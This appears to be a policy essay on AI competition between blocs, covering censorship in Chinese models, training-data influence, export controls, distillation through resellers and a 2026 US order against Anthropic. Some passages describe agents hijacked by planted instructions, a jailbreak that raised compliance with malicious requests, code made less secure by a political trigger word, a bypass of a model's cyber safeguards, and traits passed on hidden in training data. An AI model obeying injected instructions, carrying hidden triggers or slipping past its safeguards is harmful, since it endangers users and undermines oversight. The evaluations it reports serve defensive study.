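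One way for an open bloc to reduce the pressure without matching its rival is to concentrate on defence. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States develop defences against AI-enabled weapons as those weapons appear, without trying to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. A bloc that felt secure behind such defences would have less reason to put its economy under military direction. Its sense of security would depend on how far ahead the rival was, which the bloc could not learn from having a wall.

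### Evidence that would settle the question

Some of these disagreements should become easier to judge before a takeoff is complete. One sign is how long factories and robots take to build their own equivalent. If that time stays near a year in the most automated industries, a bloc that is six months behind can probably recover. If it falls towards a month, Kokotajlo is right to think that a six-month lead could be decisive.

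Analysts could test two views of diffusion by tracking the lag between the two AI frontiers. Davidson's reply to Kokotajlo implies that copying speeds up along with invention, so the lag in months should shrink as research accelerates. Kokotajlo's view implies that the lag should stay about the same or grow, while the gap in capabilities becomes much larger. Export controls and secrecy will make the results harder to interpret because they can also lengthen the lag. Analysts would need to compare fields in which followers can easily obtain the leader's products with fields in which they cannot.

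The most useful evidence on nuclear weapons would be whether AI helps navies find submarines on patrol, and how fast countries can make their arsenals safe again after a new threat appears. Governments keep most of this secret, but outsiders can watch for a nuclear power that suddenly keeps more submarines at sea, moves its launchers more often or builds many more warheads. Its leaders would probably do so only if they had begun to doubt that enough of their weapons would survive an attack.

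The pressure to imitate the rival would show up in ordinary politics. If the legislature could still inspect the government's AI projects, refuse to fund them and publish its findings, that would be evidence that Friedberg's restraints had survived. If emergency powers outlasted the emergency, or the government no longer needed the legislature to fund it, Lasswell's warning would apply even though no foreign army had ever threatened the bloc.

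## Whether AI systems carry their makers' values across borders

A bloc strong enough to survive a rival's takeoff would still have to decide whether to let in the rival's products. Drexel's idea of encoded values gives the bloc a reason to refuse them, but only if models keep their makers' norms when used abroad and those norms affect users. There is much more evidence about the first condition than about the second.

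### What Chinese rules require

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe the rules as an extension of China's older internet censorship. The state sets the limits, companies enforce them, and the Cyberspace Administration checks the companies and can fine them or shut them down.

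*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, explains how a company gets approval. The company submits 2,000 test questions covering political and other risks, and its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within the official line. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. But companies probably write those questions themselves, so a model can pass and still refuse innocent questions close to a sensitive subject. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

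Developers can comply by leaving material out of the training data, training the finished model to refuse or to recite official positions, and filtering the service that the public uses. According to Pan and Xu, the Cyberspace Administration reported that during a 2025 campaign BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved a system that blocks sensitive content. Baidu's Ernie Bot responds to some questions by suggesting a new topic and then erasing the conversation.

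A filter of this kind stays on the company's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere avoids the filter but keeps whatever the developer trained into the weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that trained-in restrictions go with every copy and adaptation of a model. R1dacted, a study cited by CEIAS, found that a locally run copy of DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers. A ban on the DeepSeek app would therefore remove only part of the censorship if local companies went on building products from the weights.

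### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They took the questions from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They usually asked each model each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

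Some of the answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether Chinese models refused only because they had learned from censored Chinese text. The models refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or poor engineering cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least of the Chinese models, although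 its academic origins might also explain that. Regulation is the most likely explanation for much of the gap, though the study cannot prove causation.

In a September 2026 preprint covering ten models, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, Liu and colleagues first asked whether Chinese models were especially reluctant about politics, compared with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the national labels among the eight models in the comparison, about a quarter of the possible assignments produced a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini made the difference disappear.

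The researchers' other experiments are more convincing because they compare each model with itself. The researchers wrote lawful, peaceful political requests and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request set in Beijing or Shanghai than the same one set in Washington and Atlanta or in invented towns. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government. General caution would not explain why these refusals match the priorities of China's internet censors, who, according to earlier research, tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

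These results suggest that a Chinese model would more readily help an American organise a petition in Atlanta than help a Chinese exile organise one about Beijing. But a model can also follow the official line without refusing a request. The CEIAS report tested four Chinese models with 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised China's foreign policy under Communist Party leadership. The table shows how often material about China displaced much or all of the answer about the other country on the ten most sensitive topics.

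| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic of a question mattered more than the country it was about. Questions about human rights or the opposition triggered the official language whether or not the country was friendly to China, while questions about food and geography got normal answers. Taiwan was the exception. When asked about its national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

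The CEIAS report asked each question only once in each language and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions or use altered versions of a model. The percentages therefore describe what an OpenRouter user might have seen in April 2026, and the same weights might behave differently on a company's own computers.

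US government tests also found that the language of a question affects the answers of at least some models. In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A later test used more questions, so its scores are not comparable. In that test, the Kimi model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

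Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew a political message from CAISI's results, saying the DeepSeek evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But academics who had no part in the work have reached broadly similar findings on censorship. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, but Solomon Messing, a political scientist, has since compared V4 Pro with eight other current models. He found it the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese, so users cannot rely on writing in English to avoid the bias.

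### Insecure code and hidden triggers

A model could also harm its users without producing any political content. CAISI tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading email and running programs, by planting malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The same DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Any attacker could exploit these weaknesses, which do not suggest that DeepSeek was working for Beijing.

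According to CEIAS, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Severe flaws became up to 50% more likely when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject, for instance by saying the code was for use in Tibet. If that is a relative increase on the 19%, the rate rose to at most about 29%, so most of the code would still have been free of such flaws.

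Someone at DeepSeek could have planted this behaviour, but censorship training could also have produced it by accident, since a model that has learned to treat Tibet as a forbidden subject may do worse on any task that mentions it. The user gets the same faulty program either way. Testers can find such triggers by changing one word at a time, as CrowdStrike did with Tibet, but they have to guess which words to try, so a clean result on a thousand subjects would not rule out a trigger on another. For a power station or an army, the risk of an undetected trigger is a stronger reason to avoid a rival's model than anything the model might write about Taiwan.

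### Slant in American models

American models also restrict political speech, sometimes in ways that suit foreign governments. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American, from an internet address in Australia. It asked them for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments in ten countries. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones.

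Individual models varied widely around the average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material about any country. Some models cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, which do not apply in Australia. The Oversight Board could not tell whether the pattern came from training data, safety training or deliberate policy, and it warns that models' own explanations are unreliable. It also used few prompts, so the figures for individual models are rough.

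Other slants in American models come from within the United States. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, told Nathan Gardels that every culture censors something, and that Western models are careful about race and gender. Gardels, in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, presents this as a reason why adaptable open models appeal to so many countries. American politicians have also begun to apply pressure. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama describe an executive order against "woke AI" that requires models bought by the federal government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. They think the order's language is more worrying than its binding rules, which cover only government purchases and are easy to meet.

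Lee is right that no model is neutral, but users can avoid a model's slant more easily in the United States than in China. If Claude refuses a request, the user can try Grok. In China, every service for the general public has to pass a test of the same political limits, and a company that ignored them would risk losing its business. A neutrality rule that covered all American models, instead of only those the government buys, would remove much of that difference.

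### Influence that a ban on models would miss

Even if a bloc excluded every Chinese model, its own models would still learn from text that the Chinese government wrote. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, traced this influence from the training data to the answers. They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for passages that matched either articles Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts or articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

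Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere online, so a developer could not remove most of the documents by blocking a list of official sites.

The researchers then further trained Meta's Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese text, on different kinds of Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

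Nobody outside the large American laboratories can repeat this experiment on those laboratories' models, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. GPT and Claude models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The researchers also asked the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer no more often than chance would predict.

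People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government even without state scripts. This could account for some of the difference, but the comparison with unscripted news makes it unlikely to explain all of it. Across 37 countries with a local language spoken mostly within that country, models tended to describe the government more favorably in that language, relative to English, in countries with less press freedom. Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern.

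This influence is strongest on people who ask questions in Chinese, including those who left China to escape its censors. The extra training also affected Llama 2's answers in English, but less. A firewall between companies would not reduce this influence. Developers could search their training data for known state scripts without closing the border.

Distillation, which laboratories mostly use to copy a model's abilities, might also pass on its attitudes. A model that learns from another's political answers will learn their slant. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that attitudes can also pass through data that shows no obvious sign of them. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same method could pass on a tendency towards harmful behaviour,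 even after the researchers had filtered the numbers for suspicious content.

In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. It disappeared when they tried to pass a trait to a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. A later post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, reports passing a liking for Stalin or Ronald Reagan between different families of models, under some conditions, through normal-looking text. That would be much closer to political influence than passing on a liking for owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

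The distillation campaigns that American laboratories complain about copy American models, so any hidden attitudes they transfer would move towards China. A bloc would have more reason to worry about its own companies. If a company used one version of Qwen to write training data for another, the two would share a base model, and hidden attitudes could pass between them even though the data looked harmless. The finished product might be sold under an American name, in which case a ban that covered only products sold as Chinese would miss it.

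### Whether exposure changes people

All these studies measured what models write, but a slanted answer may have little effect on readers. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, is confident that it has some effect. He told an audience of filmmakers that a model's answer about Tiananmen Square reflects the values of the country that made it, and he compared the resulting soft power to Hollywood's. Pan and Xu think the effect depends on who is asking, because people who already know about Tiananmen mostly ask to test the model, while people who know little may accept the answer and never learn that anything was missing.

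The best evidence that AI can change minds comes from experiments on deliberate persuasion. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so it can change what people do as well as what they say they believe.

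Everyday use differs from an experiment in deliberate persuasion. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a holiday is not debating it, and the chatbot has no instruction to persuade them. It might mention China's political system once in several months, and the user can also read newspapers and talk to friends who disagree. Small omissions could still add up over years, especially if people came to rely on one assistant for most of what they knew about the world, but such an experiment cannot measure that effect.

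The experiments are more relevant to what a hostile government could do on purpose. If it controlled an online service with millions of foreign users, it could instruct the model to campaign before an election or during a crisis over Taiwan. It could not change a model that users had already downloaded, although the developer might have trained that model to behave differently when certain subjects came up. This is a reason to treat a rival's online services more strictly than its open-weight models.

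### Changing the models, and changing China

People who use open weights can alter them, so a bloc might be able to keep a Chinese model's abilities and remove its politics. The Llama 2 experiment suggests this could take little data, since a few thousand documents were enough to change a model's opinions. Refusals may be the easiest part to undo. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick into answering, and that models could distinguish criticism from organising even when they refused both. CEIAS cites another study in which DeepSeek's private reasoning contained sensitive facts that its answers left out. In those cases the model already had the knowledge, and retraining would only have to stop it from omitting it.

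Retraining cannot restore facts that the developer removed from the data unless someone supplies them again. It may also miss a slant that appears only in some languages or on subjects nobody thought to test. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular training data without damaging the model. A company that wanted a good coding assistant could accept these limits, but a school that wanted a history tutor would have to check the model much more thoroughly and might find it simpler to pay for a different one.

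In the early days of ChatGPT, the economist Tyler Cowen made a more hopeful argument in response to Fang Binxing, who helped design China's Great Firewall and had warned that generative AI posed a big challenge to governments. Reason's *Maybe A.I. Will Be a Threat—To Governments* explains that the Great Firewall can block one web page and leave the rest of the internet open, but a model blends everything it has learned, so a censor cannot cut out a single page. Cowen predicted that the Great Firewall would collapse because AI would be so useful that Chinese people would seek out the best systems, which would be free of Chinese censorship. He also wondered what would happen once people could keep a good model on a phone.

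So far, China has avoided the choice Cowen expected it to face between letting foreign AI systems in and letting its economy fall behind. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and its own companies then built censored models that now trail the best American ones by less than a year. Most people in China can therefore get a very capable assistant without breaking any rules. If the gap grew, as it might if a takeoff began in the United States, people would be more tempted to use foreign systems, and Chinese censors would then have to make that choice.

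If Cowen is right that powerful American models would expose Chinese users to ideas Beijing wants to suppress, then a firewall's outward controls help the censors by keeping those models away from ordinary Chinese users. A government could restrict chips and model weights while still letting people in China use American chatbots, but Beijing would keep blocking the chatbots, and American laboratories would face more distillation.

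### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could learn how much of the censorship persists abroad by running the same weights on a Chinese company's service, on a foreign host and on their own computers, asking each the same questions in several languages. They could then retrain one copy and test it on subjects the retraining had not covered. If the slant disappeared on those subjects too, a bloc could rely on retraining instead of a ban. A large American laboratory could measure the effect of state media by training two small models the same way but leaving the scripted articles out of one model's data.

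Measuring the effect on people would take a longer experiment. Several thousand volunteers in a democracy could use either a Chinese or an American model as their everyday assistant for a year, without knowing which they had. Researchers would test their knowledge of Chinese politics and their views on Taiwan before and after, and check whether they had noticed anything missing. If the two groups ended the year with the same knowledge and opinions, the case for banning Chinese models would have to be based on security and dependence. If they differed, the next trial should give some users of the Chinese model a clear warning about its censorship, because a warning would do much less harm to an open society than a ban.

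## Whether a country can keep its AI technology from a rival

Only outward controls could slow a rival's takeoff, whatever a bloc does about the rival's products. These controls have to cover several inputs at once, because a laboratory that lacks one can often substitute another. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips can rent some abroad, and one that cannot run enough experiments can train on a competitor's outputs or hire someone who has already seen the results.

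### Chips and the machines that make them

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised these restrictions several times. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds, but not its newer Blackwell chips. Sales of the H200 still needed Beijing's approval, and Graylin cites remarks by Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggesting that months later Nvidia had not sold any to China.

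Smugglers bring China some of the advanced chips that the US government will not license for export. A 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because sellers usually lose track of a chip after the first sale. A shell company in Southeast Asia can order servers for a data centre that does not exist and then send them on to China. The central estimate for all of China is not much larger than the 100,000 chips in a single data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024.

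Governments could make smuggling harder by requiring chips that confirm their own location, but foreign customers might not trust them. After members of Congress proposed the idea in 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its products contained back doors.

Chinese factories are a bigger long-term threat to the controls than smugglers are. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns onto silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has withheld permission to ship one to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers therefore use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Graylin opposes broad controls but accepts that, in the short run, they have held back Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. He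 puts Chinese alternatives one or two generations behind the best Western products.

That gap may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The size of Chinese training runs suggests that the shortage of chips is real. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese run as of October 2026 used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, is about the same. Chinese laboratories are therefore more than three years behind in the scale of their training, but their models are only about half a year behind in capability.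 The laboratories have made up most of the difference in ways that chip controls don't affect, by using better methods, many of them public, and by learning from American models.

Export controls are only one reason for the shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) puts American private investment in AI in 2024 at nearly twelve times China's, though this excludes the Chinese government's large contribution. Laboratories with so much less money would buy fewer chips even without the controls.

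Tighter controls would give China more reason to replace foreign parts, and they would also lose the bloc some goodwill among its members. Graylin says existing controls have alienated allied countries' chip companies, which see their markets shrinking.

### Renting chips abroad

Export rules were developed for goods that cross a border, so Chinese laboratories can avoid them by renting chips abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for such remote use. The gap was evidently still open in September, when Amodei called for action on it.

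Renting chips should be easier to stop than smuggling them. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the owner of the data centre can see it and cut the customer off, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. The hard part is identifying the customer. Providers would have to trace the ownership of every company that rented a lot of compute, in every country that hosts American chips, and honest customers would bear some of the delay and expense. Some of the Chinese customers that providers turned away would rent from data centres that run on Huawei's chips instead.

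### Resellers and distillation

Anthropic does not offer its models in China. Since September 2025, it has also refused to serve any organisation majority-owned by companies based there, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Yet Qian (2026) found in May that Chinese developers were openly buying access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

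Customers in China buy access to Anthropic's models from "transfer stations", servers outside the country that pass requests to Anthropic as if they came from a legitimate account and send back the answers. Customers pay in Chinese currency through WeChat or Alipay. Each station relies on a chain of specialists. Some register accounts in bulk, others supply foreign phone numbers, and others study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. When someone must show their face to verify an account, agents recruit people in poorer countries to do it. Anthropic can close accounts, but a new station can open within hours because the suppliers and customers are still there.

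The prices show how weak this barrier is. Smuggled chips usually cost more than legal ones, as expected of scarce goods, but smuggled access to Claude costs less than legal access. Sellers can afford the discount partly because they split subscriptions among customers, collect free credits and sometimes use stolen credit cards. Some also cheat their customers. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by CISPA, a German information security research centre, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against nearly 84% for Google's real model.

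Station operators can also keep a copy of everything that passes through. Several Chinese developers say the profit comes from selling these records, which contain long chains of reasoning and code that a person has checked. Qian could not verify how often such sales happen. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security has warned users that these services may retain their data and expose them to espionage.

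The same kind of network lets a laboratory distil an American model in bulk. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. These figures come from the accusers, and outsiders can do little to check them. Qian adds that the accusations focus on a few laboratories and leave out the much larger market of ordinary users, whose records could also end up in training data.

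Critics reply that distillation is ordinary engineering. Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, points out that American companies use it too and that OpenAI has released tools for it. Graylin thinks American companies catch Chinese laboratories distilling their models more easily than the reverse, because American companies run their own closed models and can see who uses them, while anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model unobserved. These are fair objections to treating distillation as uniquely Chinese, but they don't show that stopping it would be pointless, since laboratories everywhere use it because it works.

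An American laboratory can make distillation harder by hiding its model's step-by-step reasoning, limiting each account's queries, and looking for similar requests across accounts. These measures inconvenience honest customers and require the laboratory to monitor them more closely. The surest defence is to keep a model off the market. If a takeoff began and the leading laboratory used its best systems only for its own research, followers could not distil them, but the rest of the bloc would also have to do without them.

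### Theft, publication and people who move

Employees can also steal secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of its trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that he downloaded files less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the judge later threw out the espionage counts, a decision that the Justice Department is appealing, and gave him a one-year prison term. The sentence came nearly three years after the download, a long time in AI development.

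In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up and four other Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected and credited the country's progress to basic research and sustained investment. Ding's conviction does not contradict the ministry's account, because it proves that he took documents but not that they helped anyone in China build a better model.

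Stolen weights would be a greater loss, because the thief would have the finished product. A model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A laboratory can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying those two terabytes would take 23 days. A 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 ways to attack a laboratory and expresses doubt that any company could yet withstand the most capable states without government help. Better security would mean isolating computers and giving fewer people access, which slows research.

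Published research is the hardest part of AI technology to keep from a rival. American export rules largely exempt it, and a published paper is immediately available to everyone. The bloc would also lose access to a great deal of research if China restricted its own in response. Graylin says that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that Chinese laboratories usually release a detailed technical paper with each major model. The leading American laboratories already keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so a ban on publication would mostly affect universities.

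Employees who leave a company still know those secret methods. Ding and Anderson mention in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. Even if a court punishes an engineer for copying files, the engineer will still remember which experiments failed. A country could hire fewer foreigners, but it would lose their work. According to CFR, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the trend of the past decade continues, there could be twice as many in China as in the United States by 2028. A bloc with fewer top researchers would probably gain more from recruiting Chinese researchers than from keeping them out.

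### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the company received a government order to block all foreign nationals from using both.

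The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it made no exception for citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

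The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the tests and found that weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If those tests were sound, the order denied attackers only what they could already get from a Chinese company.

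On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

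Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the order look unnecessary. Even so, an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too, because an online service does not know its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they now need controls to verify nationality. Such checks could let the next order spare Americans, but they would shut out honest users in Toronto and Tokyo, while some of the rival's users went through resellers. The order also gave allies a new reason to look for another supplier.

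### China's plans to withhold its own models

China is also considering restrictions on foreign access to its AI. In May 2026, a Chinese expert panel proposed three tiers of control, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. Companies would register basic open-source tools, submit advanced technology to a security review, and either leave the most sensitive models unreleased or keep them inside China. In June, the commerce ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on restricting foreign access.

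On 16 October, the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. Companies would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model passed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and none above the training threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, applying only to models trained on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security or social stability if it leaked.

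The draft would ban some exports, such as certain tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Companies would also find it harder to leave China. Manus, a Chinese start-up, moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it, but Beijing had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence wherever the company was based. Running a covered model in a foreign data centre would also count as an export, so a Chinese laboratory that rented chips abroad might need its own government's permission.

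The licensing rules and bans had not taken effect by early December 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December, although the comment period had ended on 15 November. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies in advance began on 16 October, but its scope remains unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

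The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights. As ChinaTalk points out, this gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final. Some have instead become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking abilities before releasing it. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed ban, though Alibaba had already been debating whether it was losing too much revenue by giving its models away.

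The ministry says that it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) add that China, which used to rely on imported technology, now exports it too and so has more to protect. American companies would lose something if the rules took effect. Graylin even says that Chinese laboratories, by publishing their models, become development arms of their American competitors. A bloc that wanted to keep its own technology from China but still use China's might find that Beijing had blocked exports too.

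### What the embargo on the Soviet bloc achieved

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies tried to keep technology from the Soviet bloc by coordinating their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each country enforced the lists under its own laws.

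The largest effect of CoCom's embargo was probably to delay Soviet computing. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 family of computers, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after the originals. By the 1980s, the Soviet Union was far behind in microchips and struggled to mass-produce good ones. Central planning also contributed to the delay by giving factories little reason to improve, and Soviet computing might have fallen behind even with free access to Western parts.

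The CoCom controls had serious leaks. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Both companies were in CoCom countries and misdescribed the goods to evade the controls. Soviet intelligence also ran a huge programme to collect Western technology. Western governments learned its full extent only in 1981, when a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing thousands of pages of documents to France.

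An embargo on AI has one advantage over CoCom. AI chips fall behind within a few years, so smugglers must keep supplying new ones, while a smuggled milling machine can work for decades. Most of the other differences favour the rival. The Soviet Union traded little with the West, but China dominates the supply of minerals that Nvidia's chips depend on and can withhold them. China's companies also compete fiercely with one another, so they put useful techniques to work that a Soviet ministry might have left unused. And Soviet engineers who obtained a Western computer needed years to build a factory that could copy it, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights can use them the same day if they have the chips.

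### How long the barriers could hold

The economist Alicia García-Herrero argues that a country can keep its hardware from a rival but not its software (Caixin Global, 2026). Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and distillation leaves almost no trace. Separation would therefore produce two chip industries with models still flowing between them. Both sides would pay for duplicate infrastructure without getting the security they wanted.

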